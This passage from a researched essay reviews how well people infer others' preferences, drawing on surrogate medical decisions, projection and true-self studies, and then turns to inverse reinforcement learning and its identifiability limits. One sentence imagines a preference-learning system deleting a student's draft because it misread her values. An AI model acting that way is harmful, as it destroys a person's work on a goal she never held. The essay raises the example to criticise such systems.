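Suppose the smoker's friends all agree that she wants to quit and that the first doctor's wording lulled her into continuing to smoke. The obvious way to check is to ask her. Psychologists who study how well people read each other usually do the same, asking observers to guess what someone wants, then asking that person and counting how often the answers match.

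But her answer is also a judgement. She interprets herself using much the same assumptions as her friends do, and the choice blindness experiments showed that people can sincerely explain choices they never made. Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of the criterion. We need a standard to pick out the correct judgements, but we need some judgements we already know to be correct to tell whether the standard is any good.

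Suppose people answer two-option questions about what they want correctly 80% of the time, and observers match their answers 68% of the time. With that match rate, the observers could be right anywhere from 48% to 88% of the time. They are right 88% of the time if they disagree with every mistaken answer, because with only two options they are then correct whenever the person is wrong. They are right 48% of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin, if they agree with every mistaken answer, because they then make the same mistakes.

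### Deciding for patients who cannot speak

The figure of 68% comes from medicine, where guesses about a patient's wishes can determine whether the patient lives. When patients can no longer make decisions, most US states tell doctors to ask a surrogate, usually a close relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), by David Shalowitz and colleagues, reviewed 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma from which they were unlikely to wake, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs, the surrogates were right 68% of the time.

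Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than the relatives whom the law would have appointed. Surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand also did no better than those who hadn't. This counts against the view that people understand each other because they have better evidence than behaviour, since a conversation about treatment should be close to the best evidence available.

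Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed studies of dementia and found that surrogates' accuracy in predicting patients' wishes ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In one study, surrogates who had talked with the patient in detail had nearly twice the odds of predicting correctly. In another, with 2,750 couples, talking made surrogates less likely to be unsure but no less likely to be wrong. A third study suggests that some errors have little to do with values. All the surrogates who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted the patient's wishes correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. The study had only 14 pairs, but it is plausible that two people who picture an illness differently will seem to disagree about what to do.

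Whether 68% is impressive depends on how much patients differ from one another. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates with a crude rule drawn from opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse. It uses no information about the patient's personality, religion or past. In the situations where the researchers could apply it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%.

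So people who had lived with someone for decades did not predict that person's preferences measurably better than a guess based on what most Americans want. The comparison is imperfect because these situations were probably easier than average, and where a description gave no exact odds, the researchers had to judge whether it sounded hopeful. But the result fits the view that people infer each other's preferences mostly from shared priors.

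A study of strokes, also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows how agreement can look like insight. It asked 200 patients and their surrogates to choose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and the surrogates predicted 96% of the patients' choices. But 97.5% of patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of surrogates said they would. Two people who each say yes that often, without knowing anything about each other, will agree 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 95.1% of the time. Statisticians use a measure called kappa to allow for this:

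κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is about 0.18, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused the drug. When the choice was between the drug and joining a trial whose design could change along the way, κ was −0.02.

Partners can even predict each other's preferences less accurately than a stranger who knows the statistics. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed the answers of 667 Swiss people aged 50 and over whose partners had taken the same survey. If an accident or illness left them incapacitated and unlikely to recover, 94.6% would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment. Only 81.3% of partners predicted the answer correctly. About a tenth said they didn't know. Even among those who gave an answer,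 about 91% were right, fewer than if they had all assumed that their partner would forgo treatment, as most people would.

Participants did much worse where people's preferences differ. About 42% were wrong about whether their partner cared at all about choosing where to die. Yet more than four in five believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those who felt they knew very well got slightly more answers right, but Meier and colleagues found that they also made many errors.

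All these figures measure accuracy against what patients say they would want. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can find out what patients want once they are incapacitated, which is why the studies use imagined situations. Healthy people often say they would refuse treatment in a disabled state, then later find they can live with it. If a husband predicts that his wife would want treatment and she says she wouldn't, researchers count his prediction as wrong, even though he may have foreseen her wishes better than she did.

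Some surrogates may also be judging what would be good for the patient rather than what the patient wants. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mainly educated white American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. A daughter who considers what would be good for her father may give the wrong answer about what he wants even if she hasn't misread him.

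### Guessing that others are like oneself

Surrogates also seem to rely on their own wishes when predicting someone else's. In *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, Fagerlin and colleagues (2001) studied 60 students predicting a parent's treatment preferences, and 361 elderly outpatients and their chosen surrogates. The surrogates' predictions were closer to what they would want for themselves than to what the other person wanted, and most of their errors came from projecting their own preferences.

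Social psychologists call a similar tendency the false consensus effect. In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board, and then to estimate how many other students would agree to do it. Those who agreed thought about six in ten would, while those who refused thought only about a third would. Both groups were estimating the same number, so at least one group was wrong.

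The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that this need not be irrational. A student who knows nothing about how others feel does know one relevant fact, her own answer, and she is a member of the group she is estimating. If she starts out thinking that every possible share of yes-sayers is equally probable, then after learning that *k* out of *n* people said yes, her best estimate of the share is

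(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If a student knows only her own choice, *n* is 1, and her estimate of the share who agree should be 2/3 if she agreed and 1/3 if she refused. The students' actual estimates were close to these. The two groups disagree because they have different evidence, and each has used it sensibly.

Her own answer should matter much less once she knows other people's. Suppose she learns that 8 of 20 other students agreed. Her estimate should then be 10/23, or 43%, if she also agreed, and 9/23, or 39%, if she refused. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that people kept projecting even after they learned how others answered, and gave their own answer more weight than that of another person chosen at random. Dawes's argument therefore justifies some projection, but less than people do.

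The smoker's friends can work out what projection would earn them. Suppose that they are smokers too, drawn at random from the American adults in the 2022 survey, of whom 67.7% wanted to quit. A friend who wants to quit, and assumes she does too, will be right about 67.7% of such people. A friend who is content to smoke, and projects, will be right about 32.3%. Averaged over both kinds of friend, projection succeeds

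0.677² + 0.323² ≈ 56%

of the time. Assuming the opposite of one's own wishes would succeed 44% of the time. For randomly matched people and questions with two answers, projection can never do worse than its opposite, whatever the split, and Fagerlin and colleagues did find that projecting led surrogates to the right answer more often than predicting the opposite of their own wishes. But a friend who has read the survey should ignore her own feelings about cigarettes and guess that the smoker wants to quit, which is right 67.7% of the time.

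If observers simulate others with their own minds, we would expect them to project their own preferences, so these results support the view that people can read each other because their minds are alike. They also show that simulation can mislead observers whose preferences differ from most people's. The contented smoker and the friend who wants to quit both infer other smokers' preferences from their own, and both feel equally sure, but the contented smoker is wrong about two smokers in three.

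### Whose values count as real

Observers project their morals as well as their tastes. Psychologists have studied this by asking about the "true self", the person someone is deep down. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described people who had changed and asked participants whether the change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" that had picked things up from society and other people, or from neither. Participants were more likely to attribute a change to the true self when it was for the better than when it was for the worse.

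The original study had only about 130 participants. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated it with 803 Americans and found a smaller but clear effect. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of four good changes to the true self, 2.1 of four bad ones, and 1.5 of four neutral ones, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. The changes involving alcoholism are close to the smoker's case. When someone had moved away from alcoholism, 65% of participants attributed the change to the true self, compared with 35% when someone had moved towards it.

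People differ on which changes they consider good. In a second experiment, participants read about people who had changed in ways that liberals tend to favour, such as coming to support the environment, and in ways that conservatives tend to favour, such as becoming religious. They then rated on a nine-point scale how far each person's true self had emerged.

| Participants | Changes that liberals favour | Changes that conservatives favour |
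|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Conservatives | 5.6 | 6.6 |

The figures are from Lee and Feldman, who found a much larger political difference than the original study did. They also asked how well each change fitted social norms. Changes that fitted better got higher true-self ratings, but the correlations were weak, mostly between 0.1 and 0.3. Norms therefore seem to explain only a little of what people take to be someone's real values.

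Lee and Feldman did not repeat the third of the original experiments, which Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) describe in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*. Some participants read about a man who felt a strong distaste for homosexuality but believed, on reflection, that it was perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who desired other men but believed, on reflection, that this was wrong. Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief was part of the man's true self and that the disapproving one was not, while conservatives tended to say the reverse. If participants had identified the true self with considered beliefs, they would have included both beliefs, and if they had identified it with feelings, they would have included neither.

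The same pattern appears when researchers ask directly what someone values. In one experiment, 54 students read about a man called Jim, who sometimes feels and acts against his beliefs about race and wishes he didn't. Jim either believed in discrimination but felt pulled towards racial equality, or the reverse. Students were more willing to say that he "actually values" what he felt pulled towards when it was equality. Yet their ratings of how far his feelings drew him towards it were similar in both versions, as were their ratings of how far his beliefs did.

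Judgements about lapses follow the same rule. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe discuss a story about an assassin who decides to give up killing, then kills again for the money. Most people call this weakness of will. They tend not to call it that when he decides to carry on killing but can't bring himself to do it because it feels wrong, although he goes against his own decision in both versions.

These participants all had the same description of the man. They disagreed about which parts of him belong in the reward function and which in the planner, and each decided according to their own morals. Similarly, a friend who disapproves of smoking will tend to take a smoker's wish to quit as her real preference and her smoking as a lapse. If all the smoker's friends disapprove of smoking, they will all agree, but their agreement will mainly be evidence of what they think of smoking.

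Lewis might be untroubled, since the participants seem to have followed something like his principle of charity. Dawes's argument offers a second defence of their inferences, which is that an observer's own values are some guide to what other people value. But participants already know from Jim's story what he believes and what he wishes he could change about himself, so they should need their own values much less. The political split is more damaging for a realist, because liberals and conservatives who give opposite answers about the same man cannot both be right about what is in his head, even if we don't know the correct answer.

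Watching whether the smoker is happier after she quits is not much help either in working out what she wanted, because observers' moral views can affect how happy they think she is. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe gave 161 people stories about characters who felt good nearly every day and were highly satisfied with their lives. Participants rated the happiness of characters who lived morally good lives at 6.3 out of 7, and of those who lived morally bad lives at 5.2. So an observer who disapproves of smoking may underrate how happy it makes her.

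The smoker's own account may be biased the other way. *When do circumstances excuse?* (Cullen, 2018) cites a large review of how people explain their own and others' behaviour. People attributed their own bad actions to circumstances more than they did other people's bad actions, but the pattern reversed for good actions. If the smoker is ashamed of smoking, she has her own reason to call it a lapse, and if her friends agree, they may all be flattering her.

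### Whether people read their own kind better

If success depends on shared assumptions, people should do worse with those who are unlike them. Armstrong and Mindermann rely on a 1984 study that tests part of this prediction. The psychologist Joan Miller asked people in Chicago, and Hindus in the Indian city of Mysore, to describe and explain things that people they knew had done. American adults cited lasting traits of the person about twice as often as Hindu adults. The Hindus more often cited the situation, including people's duties and relationships.

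One of the stories was about a lawyer who had a motorcycle accident. He took his injured passenger to hospital and left him there to go to court, and the passenger died. Americans tended to say the lawyer was irresponsible. Hindus were more likely to mention his duty to his client, or to suggest the passenger hadn't looked badly hurt.

Young children in the two places explained behaviour in much the same way, and the difference grew with age. This is good evidence that people learn from their culture how to interpret each other. It is weaker evidence about values and mistakes, because Miller sorted explanations into traits and circumstances. A sense of duty to a client is a value even if it comes from the lawyer's situation, and thinking that the passenger was fine is a false belief. Miller also could not tell which group was right about the lawyer.

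Cullen's experiments suggest that the two cultures have something in common despite this difference. In the first experiment, American participants read about Mark, a Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong and has vowed to stay celibate. After a fight with his father and a bottle of wine with a friend, he has sex with the friend. Participants with more negative attitudes to homosexuality were more likely to blame the circumstances (a correlation of 0.45) and less likely to say that Mark did it because he is gay. In the second, Cullen varied what American and Indian participants learned about how far Mark's behaviour depended on his circumstances. This information played no clear role in how participants in either country explained what he did. Cullen concludes that people look for excuses in the situation when an action seems too bad to come from someone's true self.

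If so, agreement between cultures is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Consulting people who grew up with different scripts won't expose a mistake that comes from a habit both groups have.

Inferences about emotions are easier to check because researchers can decide in advance which emotion an actor will portray. Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady combined the results of many such studies in 2002 and found that people recognised emotions from other cultures well above chance, but did somewhat better with members of their own national or ethnic group. Both findings are compatible with either view, although recognition across cultures favours shared minds and the advantage within groups is better evidence for shared norms. People who can recognise anger may still be wrong about what someone values.

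Differences between people in the same culture may also affect how accurately they read each other. Psychologists long attributed autistic people's social difficulties to a weak theory of mind. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other because they have different experiences and expectations. On this "double empathy" hypothesis, each group should read its own members more accurately.

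Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested a version of this in 2020 with a game like Chinese whispers, in which 72 adults in nine chains of eight passed a story from person to person. Chains of autistic people passed on as many details as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. Milton's hypothesis predicts this result, which is hard to explain if autistic people simply communicate badly.

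But there were only three chains of each kind, so one or two forgetful people could have changed the result. In 2025, Crompton and colleagues found no significant difference between matched and mixed chains in a larger study of 311 people. The larger study deserves more weight, and it leaves little support for the idea that people pass information on better to others of the same kind. In both studies, autistic people passed information to each other as well as anyone else did.

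Retelling a story also requires much less than inferring a preference, since the speaker is trying to be understood. A 2016 experiment by Elizabeth Sheppard and colleagues used a task closer to inferring a preference. Non-autistic viewers watched videos of people reacting to a researcher and had to work out what the researcher had just done, such as telling a joke or paying a compliment. The researchers knew the right answers without asking anybody. Viewers found the task harder when the person in the video was autistic. But to show that likeness explains this result, the researchers would also need to find that autistic viewers did better with autistic people.

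In one study that Clayton and colleagues reviewed, surrogates made more errors when their ratings of quality of life differed from the patient's. This suggests that a wife will predict her husband's wishes well if she thinks about illness as he does, and less well if she doesn't, which is when he most needs her to recognize the difference.

### Telling shared error from shared insight

Many dog owners share an error that researchers could check. They take a guilty look, with lowered head and averted eyes, to mean that the dog knows it has done wrong. In the terms used for the smoker, they think the dog wanted to be good and gave in to temptation. In 2009, Alexandra Horowitz tested this belief with 14 dogs. Each owner forbade the dog to eat a biscuit and left the room. Horowitz then either let the dog have the biscuit or took it away, and told the owner, sometimes falsely, whether the dog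 had eaten it.

The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the biscuit than when they hadn't. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and if anything the look was strongest in dogs that had obeyed but were scolded anyway. The look seems to be a response to an angry owner. Dogs may still regret things, but the look isn't evidence that they do. A survey of owners would never have revealed this, however many of them agreed that the look showed guilt.

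Horowitz could catch the mistake because she had arranged the facts herself. Researchers could similarly give people a reason to want something. For example, they could pay some shoppers for each chocolate bar they pick from a shelf and others for each apple, and distract half of each group so that they sometimes pick the wrong item. Observers who don't know about the payments would watch and say which choices were slips. The researchers could then check those answers against the payments, without asking the shoppers what they wanted.

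If nearly everyone calls taking the chocolate a slip, even when the shopper earned money by taking it, they share an error that their agreement alone would not reveal. If observers who approve of chocolate and observers who disapprove of it both identify the real slips, their agreement reflects some insight into what the shoppers wanted. Collette and colleagues, and Ying and colleagues, also fixed the right answers in advance, but they used slot machines and coloured gems, so their participants had nothing to approve or disapprove of.

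Nobody can set the smoker's values in this way, so a good result would support her friends' judgement only if they interpret her behaviour as they would a paid shopper's. The test also assumes that people who earn money for picking chocolate want to pick it, and someone who accepts the negated explanation would deny that.

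## Whether the missing assumptions can be written into an algorithm

Most people take it for granted that a person paid to pick apples wants to pick them. A programmer whose system infers what people want has to either write such assumptions down or build them in without noticing. Researchers have tried several such assumptions, but behaviour alone can't show that any of them is true.

### What economists assume

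Economists have worked on this since the 1970s. In the field of dynamic discrete choice, they infer people's preferences from a series of decisions, often to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past sales couldn't show what a lower one would do. A team of economists instead estimated drivers' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most Danes better off, bring in more revenue and cut carbon emissions.

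Predictions like this need people's actual rewards, and choices provide too few numbers to determine them. Suppose someone can be in three situations, with two possible actions in each. Her policy contains three independent numbers, the probabilities of taking the first action in each situation, but the observer has to find six rewards, one for each action in each situation. If the observer also has to infer how much she discounts the future and what she believes her actions will lead to, the number of unknowns rises to 19.

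Economists handle beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs about the effects of their actions match the real probabilities. An observer can then estimate those probabilities from data. If the assumption is false, the observer will mistake false beliefs for preferences. A smoker who thinks cigarettes are almost harmless will look like someone who doesn't much mind getting ill. Rawat and Rust also describe a case where economists inferred beliefs instead of preferences. Professional tennis players presumably want to win, so the economists took the reward as known and inferred what the players believed about where to serve.

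Economists often assume the discount rate too, which leaves six unknown rewards and three observed probabilities. They can close this gap by assuming they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each situation. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, researchers set the reward for giving up the story to zero. With one known reward in each situation, only one reward function fits the choices.

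The anchor has a large effect on the answer. Suppose 73% of students at a college take an evening class that leads to a qualification, and all the students share the same values and follow the noisy-choice rule with β = 1. Taking the class must then be worth one unit more than skipping it, counting the consequences of each. The students may enjoy the class, at 1, and not care about the qualification, or they may find the class tedious, at −1, and value the qualification at 2.

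An economist who sets the reward for skipping the class to zero still has to decide what life with the qualification is worth. If he sets that to zero as well, he will conclude that the students enjoy the class, and his model will fit their attendance perfectly. But if they actually find the class tedious and the college stops awarding the qualification, he will predict that 73% still come, when only 27% will.

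Some of his predictions would be right anyway. For example, if the college charged a fee worth one unit, attendance would fall to 50% under either account. Rawat and Rust cite research showing that important classes of prediction hold even when the data only partly identify the rewards.

They also show that an observer can always get a perfect fit without learning anything, by setting each reward to the logarithm of the choice probability:

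*R*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*)

For the students, this gives −0.31 for taking the class and −1.31 for skipping it. The difference is one unit, so the noisy-choice formula returns the original 73%. With these rewards, every situation has the same overall value, so the students have no reason to think ahead. Anything they do for the sake of the future looks like something they enjoy at the time. This is much like the greedy explanation of the smoker. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make the same assumption, that the person they learn from doesn't look ahead.

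### Watching people in a second environment

Cao and colleagues describe exactly which reward functions fit a noisily rational person's policy in a single environment. An observer can give each state any overall value *v*(*s*), and there will be exactly one reward function that matches both those values and the policy. With β = 1, it is

*R*(*s*, *a*) = log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *v*(*s*′)

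Here γ is the discount factor, and *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′. Setting every *v*(*s*) to zero gives the logarithm again. A person's choices depend on both what an action is worth now and what the person expects to follow from it, and the observer has difficulty separating the two.

A second environment can separate the two. Suppose another college offers the same class, but only half of those who take it get the qualification, and 50% of students take it. If *c* is the value of the class and *q* the value of the qualification, then

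*c* + *q* = 1 and *c* + *q*/2 = 0

so *q* = 2 and *c* = −1. The students find the class tedious and come for the qualification.

In practice, this works only if the two environments differ enough. If 98% of students at the second college got the qualification, attendance there would be 72.3% instead of 73.1%, and an economist would need thousands of students to detect the difference. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this approach to three environments, and to two people who share a reward function and an environment but discount the future differently. With two real people, the observer would also have to assume that they have the same values.

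Most importantly, the observer has to know the planner. The students might give the future only half the weight it has in their own values, in which case the qualification would be worth 4 to them and attendance would be the same at both colleges. Adding more colleges also wouldn't rule out the negated explanation that the students enjoy the class, dread the qualification and tend to pick the worse option.

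### Which errors an algorithm can survive

Nobody knows the human planner exactly, so it matters how wrong an observer can be about it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for the most common assumptions about the planner. They asked when an observer with unlimited data would infer a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one.

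If the observer assumes noisy rationality, they proved, this is guaranteed if and only if the person sometimes takes every available action and, in every state,

argmaxₐ π(*a* | *s*) = argmaxₐ *Q*\*(*s*, *a*)

whatever her reward function is. The left-hand side is the action she takes most often, or several actions if they tie. The right-hand side is the action that is best for her, given that she acts optimally afterwards. She can therefore make all kinds of mistakes, as long as her most common action is always the best one.

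The tea drinker who is half asleep at breakfast passes this test. An observer who assumes she is equally careful all day will still learn that she prefers tea to coffee and novels to newspapers. But her housemate wanted to know whether she would think tea worth a walk in the rain, which requires more than knowing her favourites. Skalse and Abate proved that an inferred reward function ranks every policy as the true one does only if the person follows the noisy-choice rule itself. The observer can be wrong about the value of β, but the person's β must be the same in every state, and the tea drinker's changes between breakfast and the rest of the day.

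A smoker who would rather abstain but smokes on most evenings violates even the weaker assumption of noisy rationality, that people take their best action most often. An observer who makes this assumption can get her values wrong however long they watch her.

The assumption that people always act optimally tolerates no errors. None of the standard assumptions guarantees the right optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount rate or is wrong about the effects of actions. The result about discounting surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers often choose the rate fairly arbitrarily. However, the test requires exactly the same optimal policies, and they expect a slightly wrong rate to give similar ones.

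More realistic models of people would reduce these errors but probably not eliminate them. Skalse and Abate (2024) observe in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science.

### Learning how people go wrong

A system could instead try to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) motivates this with the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks, and loses sleep over it but still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. But a system that explains her behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and delete her draft so that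 she can enjoy writing it again.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem meant that the system would need some assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't exclude the negated explanation, so they also assumed either that the system already knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

The researchers tested both versions on simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. A neural network stood in for the planner. In one version, the network learned how an agent plans from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. In the other version, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the observed behaviour.

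One of the simulated agents resembles the smoker. It discounts hyperbolically, doesn't foresee its own temptations, and chooses with some randomness. The table shows the share of the available reward a system earned by acting on the values it inferred for this agent, and how often it predicted the agent's moves after the walls changed.

| What the system assumed | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
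|---|---|---|
| The agent is optimal | 53% | 57% |
| The agent is noisily rational | 77% | 60% |
| Its planner can be learned from tasks with known rewards | 99% | 60% |
| Its planner can be learned, starting from an optimal one | 76% | 61% |
| Its planner can be learned, with no such starting point | 3% | 69% |

The system in the last row predicted the agent best, but the values it inferred were almost worthless, which is consistent with the theorem.

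Across all twelve kinds of agent, the two learning methods earned 90% and 86% of the available reward on average, compared with 80% for assuming noisy rationality and 67% for assuming optimality. But the networks of 2019 were poor planners. When the agent was optimal, a system with an exact planner earned 98%, while the learned planners earned less than 90%. Better networks should narrow that gap, but they would still need the additional assumptions.

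Those assumptions can fail for real people. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks. The shoppers paid to pick apples or chocolate would provide tasks with known rewards, but a network trained on their choices might learn how distraction affects shopping and learn nothing about craving. If the smoker smokes on most days, a network that starts from an optimal planner may infer that she likes smoking.

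### What a bias can reveal

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that an observer with the right model of a bias can learn more about preferences from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

Rational people often act the same way even when their exact values differ. Someone who always picks the better drink will make tea every morning whether she prefers it slightly or strongly. If she is noisily rational and the observer knows her β, the observer can infer how strong her preference is from how often she makes tea. A walker who went straight to the vegetarian café would show only that she preferred it to donuts, but Alice's lapse at the donut shop also showed roughly how much more she valued the café.

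Chan and colleagues measured this in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged into traffic in much the same way, so the observer learned almost nothing from watching them. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake. Watching the three-step planners reduced the observer's uncertainty about as much as cutting the four possibilities to two.

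These gains depend on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues' observer treated biased agents as noisily rational, its conclusions were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. But an observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This supports the way people reason about temptation, since they seldom know exactly how strong it is.

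Chan and colleagues used simulated agents partly because nobody has a list of real people's reward functions to check the inferred ones against, and asking people for theirs would require further assumptions. So the experiments show the benefit of having the right model of a bias, but not how to tell which model is right.

### Assuming less about the planner

Two papers from May 2026 try to manage with weaker assumptions. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not model how people make mistakes. They only put a limit, ε, on how far each person falls short of the best she could do by her own values. The system keeps every reward function that respects this limit:

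best possible reward under *R* − reward she obtains under *R* ≤ ε

When several people share the same values, the algorithm keeps only the reward functions that respect everyone's limit. Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this narrows them to roughly those that make the right behaviour optimal, even if nobody in the data behaves close to optimally.

Suppose an evening with a cigarette is worth *x* to a smoker and an evening without one is worth 1 − *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 1. She smokes on seven evenings out of ten. If her friends tell the system that she falls short of the best she could do by at most 0.2 per evening on average, it keeps every *x* from about 0.36 to 0.83. Within that range, she could prefer smoking, prefer abstaining, or be indifferent. Kim and colleagues recognise that reward functions which make all behaviour equally good can remain, and they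 add rules for choosing among the reward functions that are left.

The method also assumes that the declared limits do not exclude the true values. If the smoker cares only about abstaining, *x* is 0 and she falls short by 0.7 per evening, so a limit of 0.2 excludes her true values, and more data about her would not correct this.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, allow a person to be careful about some things and careless about others. Their example is someone showing a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. In their model, the probability of a movement τ is

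P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ measures a feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much she cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention she pays to it. Her movements can reveal only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ, just as the tea drinker's choices revealed only the product of β and her preference. If she pays no attention to the laptop, βᵢ is zero and any value of θᵢ fits her movements.

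Merker and colleagues' robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person demonstrating that it is uncertain about them, and asks for another demonstration that takes them into account. In simulations and with a real robot arm, this recovered people's preferences better than asking about features at random. The method works if people attend to a feature once the robot mentions it, and if the new demonstrations show what they cared about all along. Both conditions are plausible when the robot mentions a laptop. With the smoker, inattention isn't the main problem, and a question about her health might change what she wants as well as reveal it.

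Some researchers consider changing people's behaviour to suit the algorithm. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that they reveal more. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies whether researchers can influence people to express their preferences in the way a model assumes. Such influence is a kind of mindshaping, and it too could make people easier to predict without revealing their values more accurately.

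### Looking inside

Even a complete record of behaviour does not determine the planner, so an observer might also examine the agent's internal mechanism. Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, an observer can find out what the agent does in any situation. White-box access also shows how the agent works, but this is like reading a program in which random strings have replaced all the names. Structured white-box access adds labels saying which parts hold beliefs, which hold preferences and which select actions. Armstrong thinks people have a mixture of black-box and structured white-box access to each other, because their theory of mind supplies labels.

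He thinks simplicity is a good guide for inferring how an agent works from what it does, but not for deciding which of its parts to label beliefs or preferences. Suppose a program has one part for beliefs and another for preferences, and both feed into a part that selects actions. Someone could swap the first two labels without changing the diagram. They could also label nearly the whole program the action selector, leaving only wires to count as beliefs and preferences, which gives the indifferent planner again.

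One commenter thought that preferences might be possible to find because they simplify the description of behavior. For example, ice hockey teams change ends after the first period, and anyone who knows that each team wants to score in its opponents' goal can describe the new pattern of play very briefly. Armstrong replied that empirical study is needed to learn whether an agent without a human theory of mind would also find it easy to separate out preferences in this way.

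Further requirements can rule out bad labels, such as a requirement that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. But this is an assumption about what counts as a preference, and it could mislead even an observer with a complete map of the smoker's brain. If her craving has been steady for twenty years while her resolve to quit comes and goes every week, the craving is the better candidate by this test for what she really wants.

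The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has instead proposed scoring candidate goals by how well a program pursues them. One way is to calculate the fraction of randomly chosen policies that would serve a goal at least as well as the program does, and then penalise complicated goals. Suppose the smoker smokes on eight evenings out of ten, and a random policy tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to smoke.

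| Candidate goal | Random policies that do at least as well | Score in bits, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke | 5.5% | 4.2 |
| To abstain | 98.9% | 0.02 |
| Nothing | 100% | 0 |
| To do exactly what she does each evening | 0.1% | 10 |

The last goal scores best before the penalty, but listing what she does on ten evenings takes about ten bits, so the penalty cancels its advantage. Smoking is then the best explanation. The score therefore rules out the indifferent and greedy explanations, which a simplicity prior alone could not exclude.

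It does so by assuming that people pursue their goals better than chance. This is a normative assumption, and it is false of someone who wants to abstain but smokes on eight evenings out of ten. Observing more evenings like these would only raise the score for smoking. An observer using the method also has to decide whether to judge success by what happens or by what the person expected to happen. An observer who goes by what happens would conclude that Ben wanted the anchovies.

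### How closely these assumptions resemble people's

Some of these assumptions formalize ones people already make. Assuming a limit on how far someone falls short of her own values and starting from an optimal planner are both cautious forms of the principle of charity. The known rewards in Shah and colleagues' tasks are like what people take for granted about strangers, such as that they don't want a scorpion in the bedroom.

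The assumption of rational expectations is much less like ordinary reasoning, because people readily explain odd behaviour by ignorance. People also learn from comparisons that hold someone's values fixed, such as comparing the same man drunk and sober, whereas Cao and colleagues' method holds the planner fixed and changes the environment.

People also change their assumptions to suit the case, while most of these algorithms apply one assumption to everything a person does. Evans and colleagues' model is an exception, but only because its designers included both temptation and false beliefs as possible explanations.

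Writing an assumption down lets other people see it and object. A friend who disapproves of smoking may not notice that his disapproval affects which of a smoker's actions he calls lapses. If he had to state a limit on how far she falls short of her own values, other people could ask how he chose it. He would have trouble answering, because he can't tell how far short she falls without some idea of what she wants.

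## Whether machines can learn the assumptions from people

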